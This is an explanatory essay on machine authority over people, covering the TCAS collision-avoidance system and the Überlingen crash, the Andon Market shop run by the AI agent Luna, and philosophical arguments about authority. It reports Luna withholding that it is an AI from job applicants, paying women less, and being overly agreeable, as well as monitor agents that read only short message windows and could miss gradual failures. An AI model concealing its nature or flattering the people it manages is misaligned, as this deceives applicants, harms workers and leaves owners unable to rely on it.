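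In the comparison group, 57 percent of managers said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, while 15 percent of American adults were willing to work under an AI supervisor. These managers were unusually keen on AI, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The label did little to change managers' enthusiasm for AI or their views on how much authority to give it, so a questionnaire about those attitudes would not have revealed the drop in error checking.

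## A deployed automation that commands: collision avoidance in aircraft

Airline pilots have followed commands from a machine for decades, although most Americans say they would refuse a job under an AI supervisor. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, commands the crew to climb or descend. It became mandatory in the United States in 1993 and in Europe in 2000. Pilots must now follow its commands even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. This rule was much less clear before two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002.

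### From a distance to an order

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. A transponder is a radio that replies automatically, usually with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses the replies to work out how far away each aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing, without help from equipment on the ground.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that the computer decides by time and not by distance. (EUROCONTROL is a European air traffic management organisation, and ACAS is the general name for this kind of system.) In its simplest form, the time to closest approach is the distance r divided by the closing speed v:

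t = r / v

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour) would meet in 30 seconds.

This formula fails when two aircraft drift together slowly, because a small turn could then close the gap with almost no warning. TCAS therefore shortens the distance before dividing:

t = (r − D²/r) / v

D is a safety distance that depends on altitude. With a D of 1.1 nautical miles, the time in the first example barely changes, from 30 seconds to 28.5. But if the aircraft are 1.2 nautical miles apart and closing at only 20 knots, the time falls from 216 seconds to 34.5.

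The calculation also assumes that the aircraft are on a collision course, which they usually aren't. TCAS gives no order if it can reliably estimate that they will pass far enough apart horizontally. It also gives no order unless they are within several hundred feet of each other vertically or about to reach the same altitude.

| Own altitude | Warning (seconds before closest approach) | Order (seconds before closest approach) | D for an order (nautical miles) | Vertical gap sought (feet) |
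|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350 feet above ground to 5,000 feet | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 600 |

The warning is a recorded voice saying "Traffic, traffic". Pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre yet. An order may follow. It is officially called a "resolution advisory", but following it is not optional.

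To choose an order, the computer projects where the aircraft would be at closest approach if it climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

The projection allows the pilot five seconds to react. Suppose two aircraft are level at 36,000 feet and 35 seconds from collision. If one starts to climb after five seconds and takes about three more to reach the full rate of 25 feet per second, it gains roughly 710 feet by the time they would have collided. That exceeds TCAS's 600-foot target even if the other aircraft does nothing. If the crew first discusses the order for another ten seconds, the aircraft gains only about 460 feet.

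The computer reassesses the situation every second and may order a faster climb, a gentler one or a reversal. When the danger has passed, it announces "Clear of conflict", and the crew returns to the controller's last instruction.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were cruising at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at a right angle near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. The Boeing was a cargo flight with two pilots. The Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

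One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict alarm and the main telephone lines, and the remaining controller was busy with a delayed Airbus at a second workstation. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. The Zurich controller would have had to act by 21:33:49 (universal time) to keep the aircraft properly separated, but he did not act until a minute later.

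| Time | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot starts one about two seconds later | TCAS orders a climb just as the crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
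| 21:35:19 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the contradiction at once. "It says: climb," he told the others. The instructor, who was in command, answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" But he was sitting behind the pilots with no official duties on that flight, and the instructor had already decided. When TCAS ordered a faster climb, the copilot pointed it out again, but this had no effect, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

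The controller never knew about either order. He turned his attention back to the Airbus when he saw the Tupolev descending, and did not hear the Boeing's report. His radar would have been little help, because it refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He had also told the Tupolev's crew to look for the traffic on their right when it was on their left.

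TCAS could in principle have reversed both orders, sending the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down. But the software would do this only if the Boeing was more than 100 feet above the Tupolev, and the two aircraft never met the conditions for a reversal as they descended together.

The BFU believes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the TCAS command if the controller had not spoken first. He gave his instruction seven seconds before the TCAS command and explained that there was crossing traffic, and controllers' instructions are normally binding. The instructor may also not have realised that the Boeing's crew was probably receiving the opposite command from TCAS.

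### Which order came first

The rules gave the instructor some grounds for his choice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, said that TCAS-type systems were meant to "assist" pilots, who could exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Another ICAO document warned pilots not to manoeuvre against the system's order, but it was mainly a set of technical specifications. Neither document clearly specified what pilots should do if the controller's instructions conflicted with the system's.

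The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. A pilot could take this to mean a final defence when control had failed, or a substitute when no controller was available. The Tupolev's manual described correctly following controllers' instructions, together with looking out of the window, as the most important protection against collisions. It also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, and that night the crew could not obey this rule while following the controller's instructions.

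BFU found that the crew's descent against the TCAS order and the controller's late instruction were both immediate causes of the accident. It listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the deeper causes. Three months after the collision, it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after its order.

According to EUROCONTROL, pilots must now follow a TCAS order even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A crew that gets a conflicting instruction answers "Unable, TCAS RA". Once the crew has reported an order, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path, and is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic if it has left its assigned course. One radio call marks the transfer of control from the controller to the machine, and another marks its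 return.

The handover can still fail, because a controller who hasn't heard the crew's report may keep giving instructions. Some countries now send TCAS orders to controllers' screens automatically, which BFU had recommended making possible. ICAO has not published operating rules for this practice, and the crew still has to report the order by radio.

### How often pilots obey

Crews do not always follow TCAS orders, even under the revised rules. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's report on nine million flight hours of European radar data, classed only 38 percent of the orders as followed. In 58 percent of cases, the crew either did not follow the order or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share that flew the opposite way at 34 percent.

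Slow responses explain some of this. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the order, though crews were still not following almost a third of orders correctly. An aircraft that is climbing when TCAS orders a descent will also keep climbing for a moment, even if its pilot obeys at once. But 12 seconds is a large part of the 15 to 35 seconds that a crew normally has.

The full report, by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), also looked at how crews set the equipment. TCAS has a mode that gives warnings but no orders, which crews may use in some cases, such as after an engine failure. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the work, about 50 aircraft a day flew in this mode for longer than the rules allowed.

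The study did not investigate why pilots responded as they did, which radar cannot show. It also could not establish how much danger the disobedience caused. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that the study found several cases in which a wrong response left much less vertical separation between aircraft, but too few for a statistically significant conclusion.

In the experimental runs reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of the time an order was active, but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. The compliance rate depends heavily on how compliance is defined. For example, a pilot who responds late and then flies perfectly does well on the first measure but fails the second.

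### Why pilots deviate

EUROCONTROL gives three main causes of wrong responses: pilots misread or mishear the order, give priority to the controller, or trust their own judgement, often because they think they can see the other aircraft. They may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the crew of the right one may be about to manoeuvre on an order of their own.

Some misunderstandings came from the wording of TCAS's commands. An older version announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that many climbed or descended faster instead. The current version announces "Level off, level off".

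Pilots also have reason to think that many orders are unnecessary. In Europe, TCAS issues more than two-thirds of its orders while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers require. Most orders come in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. Suppose one aircraft is climbing fast towards 33,000 feet and another is level at 34,000. The first crew knows that its autopilot will stop the climb, but TCAS has no access to the autopilot's settings and detects only two aircraft closing quickly.

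In this case the pilot has information that the machine lacks. The rule still requires the crew to obey, because they cannot reliably tell during the encounter whether an order is unnecessary. The autopilot might be set to the wrong altitude, or the other aircraft might be leaving its own altitude. Pilots can avoid many of these orders by slowing their climb near the assigned altitude, if the controller hasn't specified a climb rate.

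Fear of blame may also play a part. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions pilots who hesitate to respond because they have a controller's clearance or expect the authorities to question them later. It adds that crews who do not respond effectively take responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

Training also has gaps. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained only about 30 percent of the time for the less common orders, such as crossing the other aircraft's altitude. About 5 percent of pilots involved in cases of disobedience reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but never practised following an order in a simulator.

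### New logic and automatic flying

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) point out in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the fixed rules in TCAS are hard to modify. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces them with a table that a computer calculates in advance. The calculation uses a Markov decision process, as the Friday office assistants do, but here the decision is whether to give an order and which one.

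Each possible action has a penalty, which rises with the risk of collision and with needless disruption. Every second, ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, estimates where both aircraft are and how they might move, looks up the penalties and picks the action with the lowest one. It can give an order where TCAS would not, and vice versa. Like TCAS, it always produces the same output from the same inputs.

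ACAS Xa changes little for pilots. The displays, most of the spoken orders and the required responses stay the same, and it can coordinate with an older TCAS in the other aircraft. Fewer unnecessary orders might make pilots more willing to obey, but better calculation doesn't help if a crew chooses to follow the controller's instruction instead.

Automatic execution addresses disobedience more directly. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the order by hand, but some Airbus aircraft have a function that lets the autopilot fly it. The pilot then no longer has to act within five seconds and can disobey only by deliberately intervening. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of orders in crowded airspace.

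When Pritchett and Fleming tested automatic execution, full compliance rose overall, but compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude fell sharply. The published summary does not include an explanation. Such an order sends the aircraft towards the traffic before taking it clear, so pilots may have been more inclined to intervene.

### When obedience is reasonable

Crews have reason to obey TCAS even if it is no more capable than they are overall, because it has a more recent measurement of the other aircraft's relative position and coordinates with the TCAS on that aircraft. BFU accepts that the pilot should keep the final decision in principle, but argues that in this situation he has no better basis for one than TCAS provides. This resembles a general argument for authority, that people sometimes do better by following a directive than by acting on their own judgement.

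Coordination makes obedience more important, because each crew's safety depends on the other's response. A pilot who climbs when ordered to descend may meet an aircraft that is climbing correctly. EUROCONTROL warns that a wrong response can create more risk than having no TCAS.

Obeying an unnecessary order, by contrast, usually only moves the aircraft a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work. The orders concern only vertical movement and last for seconds, so engineers can test the logic against large numbers of recorded and simulated encounters before regulators approve it. Pilots can learn and practise the whole set of orders, though some airlines don't require it.

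The rules also specify when the machine must give way. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority over TCAS orders, and TCAS gives no orders close to the ground. A crew may refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft, but even then it must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one ordered, which limits the harm a refusal can do to the other crew.

The drone agent in the earthquake search would meet few of these conditions. If it sends the medic down the river path, it is relying on a map that may not show the flood, and she may have better information. A wrong order could kill her, and she usually has time to ask a question. If the rescue service ranked the agent above the dispatcher, the agent's orders would be no better informed.

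### Command without most of leadership

TCAS performs some leadership functions. It monitors the situation, detects a problem, chooses a course of action and directs pilots, who must comply. For about half a minute, it also coordinates two crews who have never met.

But the system sets no goal beyond keeping the aircraft apart, and does not decide where they go, who flies them or what happens afterwards. It cannot assign work within a cockpit, train a hesitant pilot or find out what the crew knows. Human leaders do much of their work before a crisis, by building the shared understanding that lets a team act quickly. In aviation, regulators, airlines and instructors have to do that work because the system cannot.

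TCAS could not provide the kind of leadership that the Tupolev's crew needed. Twenty-eight seconds after its first order to climb, it responded to their continuing descent by ordering a faster climb. A person giving the orders could have asked why they were descending, or told them that the other aircraft was descending too. The copilot had the right information but too little standing to change the instructor's mind.

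## A field case of an AI agent managing shop staff

TCAS directs trained crews for seconds at a time, using logic that regulators have approved. An AI agent called Luna has had a much less tightly defined job since April 2026, running Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. It hires the staff, sets their hours and gives them instructions. In August it recommended dismissing an employee, and the shop's owners did so.

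The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. The company took a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna stocked candles, books, games and branded merchandise. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

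### Luna's tools and its overseers

Luna works through security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Staff talk to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says Luna can use Slack to hand out tasks, respond to sales, ask for a photograph of the shop or change the rota. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent runs Andon Labs' shops and cafés, and other agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and customers' messages. So Luna seems to direct software as well as people.

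Luna generated Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* 13 days after the opening. The post adds a bank account, stock records and the shop's website to the list. It describes Luna ordering stock and changing shifts without approval, and turning to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. It also claims that Luna is responsible for the outcomes. But Andon Labs signed the lease, and it would still owe $7,500 a month in rent if Luna's plans failed.

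Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's staff. The company guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters, such as paying someone whose shift Luna has cancelled. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

Automatic checks may miss a gradual failure. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a second set of AI agents that monitored the company's earlier agents for obviously harmful or unintended behaviour. To save money, the company had these monitors read only a short stretch of messages at a time, so it also reviewed the agents' records periodically. Such a monitor might notice a threat in a message to an employee, but it would be unlikely to notice that Luna had stopped applying one of its own rules weeks earlier.

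### Hiring and pay

Luna advertised on the jobs website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some got an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune reports two full-time employees at the shop. Pirate Wires (2026), which interviewed one of the staff, reports three employees before the dismissal, at least one of them part-time.

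Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI if they didn't ask. It explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Luna was probably right that some candidates would lose interest, as the Quinnipiac poll suggests. That is also the best argument for telling them, because applicants who don't know that the manager is a machine can't refuse it as a leader before taking the job.

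Luna also set women's pay $2 an hour lower than the pay of the man it hired, according to Success. With two or three employees, the gap isn't enough to show that sex was the reason, because one person's experience or negotiating could produce it. An owner would still need to investigate, and asking Luna might not be enough, since a language model's explanation of a decision may not describe what produced it.

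### Hours and time off

Luna had the shop ready to open but failed to staff it properly. SFist (2026) reports that the staff schedule was missing at the opening, while The Next Web and Moneywise report that it was missing on the second day, when Luna emailed every employee asking someone to come in. Luna later scheduled too few people for the weekend rush and changed the plan after discussing it with the team. This was a modest case of team adaptation, in which people supplied the information and the agent revised the schedule.

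Luna rarely said no to staff. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article from The Decoder, reports Andon Labs' figures for Luna and for Mona, an agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm. The two agents approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. According to LobsterBlog, the usual reply to latecomers was "no worries".

Because the totals combine two businesses, they don't show how lenient Luna alone was. Approving 26 requests might also have been sensible if someone was always available to cover. But Luna once approved seven working days in a row. California law may require extra pay for that, and Andon Labs would have been liable as the employer.

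The company had already lost money because an earlier agent was too agreeable. That agent ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the AI company Anthropic, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

### Rules, monitoring and feedback

Luna was quicker to write rules than to apply them. After camera footage showed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour, it updated the staff handbook. Writing a rule is a single task with a clear end, but applying one requires a manager to remember it, keep count of each person's lapses and raise the matter without being asked.

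The staff's opinions of Luna vary. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called his job "the easiest job I've ever had" and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's finances than about the dismissal. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* sums up the view of employees and Andon Labs as "kind, but sometimes dumb".

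Having a single leader also made the shop fragile. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a digital psychiatry group at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed. The mugs finally arrived broken. A human manager would normally put someone in charge of the till before leaving the shop.

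### The dismissal

Luna wrote its attendance policy six days before hiring the employee it later recommended dismissing. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. On one day when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

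Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model works from the text it is given at each step, so a rule in an old file has no effect until the agent looks it up.

The employee also ignored instructions. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna had been giving orders for months, but this employee had evidently learned that ignoring them had few consequences.

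Andon Labs eventually stepped in. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that staff asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy but first proposed a warning rather than dismissal. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes the warning as formal, while TechFeed describes it as verbal.

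Someone at Andon Labs then pointed out that the employee had already been through several formal discussions, including written warnings. Luna reviewed the full record, listed the lateness, the spending and the ignored instructions, and recommended dismissal. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation to dismiss the employee and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires, Luna had advised that a person tell the employee in a conversation. Barmann writes that Luna itself informed the employee, but The Next Web and TechFeed both report that people carried out the dismissal.

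It is less clear what warnings the employee had received. The Next Web reports that Luna had given progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training over several months, which is hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' figure of 27 late arrivals and no warnings. The accounts could both be true if the warnings concerned other conduct or came after the period the figure covers. The discrepancy matters because the reminder about earlier warnings moved Luna from a caution to a dismissal.

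Andon Labs called the decision "the first time (to our knowledge) an AI boss has fired a human employee", but acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act. LobsterBlog argues that the human manager had made it clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" does suggest that the answer is no, and Luna, which had agreed to every request for time off, might well have agreed to the dismissal too.

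Luna assembled the case and recommended a course of action, both part of a leader's work. But people noticed that the problem needed a decision, supplied a missing fact and had the final say. If nobody had intervened, the employee would probably have kept arriving late.

### Replaying the decision with other models

To see whether Luna's recommendation was specific to one model, Andon Labs ran the same scenario three times on each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time. More capable models tended to recommend it more consistently, although GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did. In a later test, GPT-4o, an older model that critics had called too eager to please, recommended dismissal in 20 percent of runs.

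Three runs show little about how consistent a model is. A model that recommended dismissal 80 percent of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time. And if the replay included the staff's prompts, it tested what each model would recommend once someone had raised the subject, but Luna's main failure was not raising it.

The replay also used a single case, in which dismissal was easy to defend. A model that recommended dismissing everybody would have looked just as decisive. Petersson fears that developers are training models to be more "ruthless" in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live under such managers. Testing for ruthlessness would require a second case with an employee who deserved to stay, such as one who was late because of a medical appointment. The labour-ward experiment included a similar contrast by mixing good and bad advice.

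Andon Labs also replayed the search for a replacement, with more worrying results. Luna had recommended a candidate who missed the first scheduled interview and had changed jobs often. In all 21 replays, the AI also recommended hiring the candidate and treated the job changes as broad experience.

When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, they recommended checking references before hiring in 18 of the 21 runs. In the real shop, Luna could not reach any of the referees. It gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. The company then required at least one confirmed reference, and the candidate did not get the job.

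Every model made the same hiring recommendation at first, so switching models would not have helped. The company's rule did help, because it prevented a favourable impression from outweighing the missing references. People also had to set the rule, since Luna had recommended hiring even after failing to reach the referees.

### Conflicting dates, models and losses

The best available date for the shop's opening is 1 April 2026, from Pirate Wires, which interviewed an employee who had worked there from the start. KTVU reported only that the shop had opened less than two weeks earlier, and TechFeed's date of April 2025 is a mistake.

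Reports also differ on which model Luna runs on. SFist named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, and The Next Web repeated this in August, but The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna in between. If so, one model could have produced much of the early leniency and another the recommendation to dismiss.

The shop has lost money, but it is hard to say how much. An early figure was about $13,000. The Hustle later reported that the shop was "down $62k" after four months. LobsterBlog gives a remaining balance of $61,186 after five months, which implies that $38,814 of the original $100,000 had gone. The Hustle may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. Neither figure fully measures the loss, because a bank balance leaves out unsold stock and unpaid bills.

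The headline of OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the dismissal to financial losses. The shop was losing money months earlier and apparently still was by mid-September, since Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGATE report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

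The losses are a poor measure of how well Luna leads people. Luna estimates that the shop must take in about $500 a day to break even, and the rent alone is about $250 a day. Luna's choice of goods probably hurt sales, but a human manager might also have struggled to cover that rent by selling candles and books. The missed rota and the unapplied attendance policy are more direct evidence of how Luna manages staff.

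### What one shop can show

Andon Market shows that an agent can recruit people, direct them for months and recommend a dismissal that the owner accepts, and it also shows how such an agent can fail. But with two or three employees and no comparison shop, it can't show how often agents fail or whether a person would have done better. Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner, which seems likely but is untested.

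Andon Labs owns the shop, employs the staff, wrote the prompts and ran the replays, and most press accounts of the dismissal rely on what it published. It also has a stake in the result, and Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool. Y Combinator's recruitment page *Andon Labs* describes the company as building "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop". Evidence that agents can manage people would support that aim, and evidence that they do it badly would support the need for safety work.

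Still, the company published details that weaken its own main claim, including the forgotten handbook and the need for prompting. Outsiders have confirmed some of the problems. Torous and Noorily dealt with Luna as customers, and an employee told Pirate Wires about the shop's easygoing supervision.

The staff's willingness to work under Luna is harder to interpret. They know that Andon Labs guarantees their pay and can overrule the agent, so they risk little by accepting it as their manager. People whose wages depended entirely on Luna's judgement might obey it more carefully and also resent it more.

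### Managing people by software at scale

Ride-hailing companies and warehouses have for years used software to direct workers, a practice that researchers call algorithmic management. A ride-hailing app offers a driver the next trip, sets the fare and collects passengers' ratings, and a driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the app. Warehouse software assigns a worker the next item to fetch and records how long the worker takes.

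These systems usually direct people one at a time. A driver seldom needs to know what another driver is doing, and the software handles most of the coordination. A company can therefore manage thousands of workers with the same rules, but this takes less teamwork than running even a small shop, where one employee's absence leaves another alone with the customers.

A simple program of this kind could also have done the part of the job that Luna neglected, by counting the late arrivals and issuing a warning after the third. It would have been less useful for deciding whether an employee could leave the shop to buy snacks, because that depended on who else was there.

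The opposite danger is that an automated system carries out a rule that nobody meant to apply. The Conversation describes a man named Diallo, who lost his job because a previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then acted on the missing renewal, and no AI weighed his case. His managers could not explain what had happened or overrule it.

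## Arguments and laws on whether an automated agent may lead

Luna could recommend dismissing an employee, but the decision was up to Andon Labs, the legal employer. The staff were willing to take Luna's instructions, but that doesn't settle whether Luna had any right to give them. Philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from. Lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to specify which decisions about workers a machine may not make alone.

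### Functions, delegated authority and authority of one's own

People who say that a machine leads a team may mean only that it performs leadership functions, which researchers can check by observation. The drone agent in the earthquake search performs a leadership function whenever it works out which street the medic should search next, whether or not she has to go there.

They may instead mean that the agent exercises authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. If the rescue service requires medics to follow the agent's route instructions, a medic who refuses one is disobeying the service. The service can narrow the delegation, withdraw it or overrule a particular order. It can't delegate authority it doesn't have, so if it may not order its staff into a burning building, it may not have the agent do so either.

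A much stronger claim is that the agent has authority of its own, so the medic ought to obey it even if nobody appointed it. People sometimes seem to have such authority. When a passing structural engineer shouts at bystanders to get away from a wall, they arguably ought to obey her although she has no rank. Few would say the same of software, but one influential theory of authority comes close to allowing it.

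### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out this theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people who obey. The medic already has reasons to act before anybody gives her an order, for example to reach survivors quickly and to stay alive herself. According to Raz, another party normally has authority over her if she is likely to comply better with those reasons by treating its directives as binding than by working out for herself what to do.

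A binding directive replaces the medic's own weighing of the same considerations, and she benefits from an agent's greater accuracy only if she obeys it even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose she has to judge whether damaged walls will hold. She is right 80 percent of the time, and an agent with vibration sensors is right 95 percent of the time. If she always follows the agent, she will also be right 95 percent of the time. If she follows it only when she agrees, she will be right 80 percent of the time, because in a yes-or-no choice that amounts to following her own judgement.

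Raz later made explicit a further condition, that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. An algorithm might be better than the medic at predicting whom she would be happy to marry, but she would have no duty to obey it, because people have good reason to make that choice themselves.

This kind of authority can depend on the subject and the person. The agent might have authority over the medic about walls but not about the river path, because she can see the flood and it can't. It might have authority over a new volunteer but not over an engineer who judges walls better than it does.

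Nothing in the theory requires anybody to have appointed the agent. If the accuracy figures were right, its warnings about walls could bind the medic even if the rescue service had never authorised them. Conversely, an agent that the service had properly put in charge might lack authority in Raz's sense because its orders made people's decisions worse. (The medic might still have reason to respect the service's arrangements as a whole, since a search in which everyone chose their own leader would soon fall apart.)

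Raz did limit what can hold authority. In *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985), he argued that trees cannot have authority over people because they cannot communicate with them, and that an authoritative directive must be, or at least purport to be, somebody's view of what its subjects ought to do. Agents built on language models communicate easily, but whether they have views is disputed. The rescue service could avoid the problem by adopting the agent's output as its own view, but the authority would then belong to the service.

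### A safety command and a manager's discretion

Raz's theory of authority applies most easily to narrow safety commands. When the collision-avoidance system TCAS orders a pilot to climb, the pilot already has a decisive reason to avoid the other aircraft, has less information about its path than the system does, and loses little by not making the decision himself.

A manager's wide discretion is a much harder case. Suppose an agent running a shop tells an employee to work on Sunday. The order may serve some of her own reasons, since she agreed to do the job and doesn't want to leave a colleague alone with the customers. Several rotas might work equally well, and someone has to pick one, so an agent that draws up good rotas could have some authority over who works when. But the order might serve only the owner's wish for more sales. Raz's test concerns the reasons of the person who obeys,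 so skill at raising profits does not by itself give the agent authority over the employee.

It is also hard to find out whether a manager's orders pass the test, because nobody can replay a year in the shop with the employee making her own decisions. The more of her working life the agent controls, the more often it will decide things she has reason to decide herself, such as how to comfort an upset customer.

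Dismissal hardly fits Raz's theory, which explains when someone ought to follow a directive. A dismissal ends a worker's employment whatever she does next, and it usually serves someone else's interests. It needs a different justification, for example that she broke her contract and the employer treated her fairly. Raz's account is therefore little help with dismissal, the decision by machine managers that lawmakers have regulated most closely.

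### Who answers for a bad order

One objection to letting an agent lead is that it can't be punished for a reckless order as a person can, because it has no job, reputation or liberty to lose. Its owner can switch it off or retrain it, but that is closer to repair than to punishment. If sanctions exist mainly to make leaders careful, training could do the same for an agent. That answers only part of the objection, because an injured medic may feel entitled to an account from whoever sent her into danger, however careful they were.

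The usual solution is an accountable principal, a person or organisation that gives the agent its powers and must answer for how it uses them, as employers already must for much of what their employees do at work. The medic then has someone to complain to or sue, and the service has a reason to test the agent before putting it in charge. But this justifies only delegated authority. If the agent's orders are acceptable because the service answers for them, the agent is exercising the service's authority.

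An accountable principal must also be able to influence what the agent does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. If the agent gave each team an instruction every 40 seconds, a duty officer overseeing six teams would have to check nine instructions a minute. Holding him responsible would give the medic someone to blame but would hardly protect her. Whoever decided that one officer could oversee six teams should bear most of the responsibility.

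### Orders that people cannot contest

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that public decision-making needs more than good results to be legitimate, because the people it affects should be able to understand it and take part. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people make decisions. Algorithms can undermine understanding and participation when organisations collect data secretly or when nobody can follow the algorithm's reasoning. Publishing the data would address only the secrecy. Danaher is pessimistic about the remedies because people may not want to give up systems that work well, and it may be hard to involve people meaningfully without losing the systems' benefits.

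He wrote about public decisions, but his argument partly applies to teams. The medic can tell the dispatcher that the river path is under water and get a different order. An opaque agent might answer her fluently without taking the flood into account. Contesting an order can bring in information that the leader lacks, so it is useful even to someone who cares only about results.

However, human decisions can be opaque too. The nurses who trained the labour-ward software found it hard to explain how they weighed their reasons, and an experienced commander may act on a hunch. Followers most need somebody who will hear an objection and can change the decision. An appeals process can provide that without anyone understanding every step of the computation. Appeals work for a suspended account or a missing payment, but the medic can't wait for one when a wall is about to fall. She needs the right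 to refuse urgent orders on the spot, and the agent needs to have earned enough trust that she seldom refuses.

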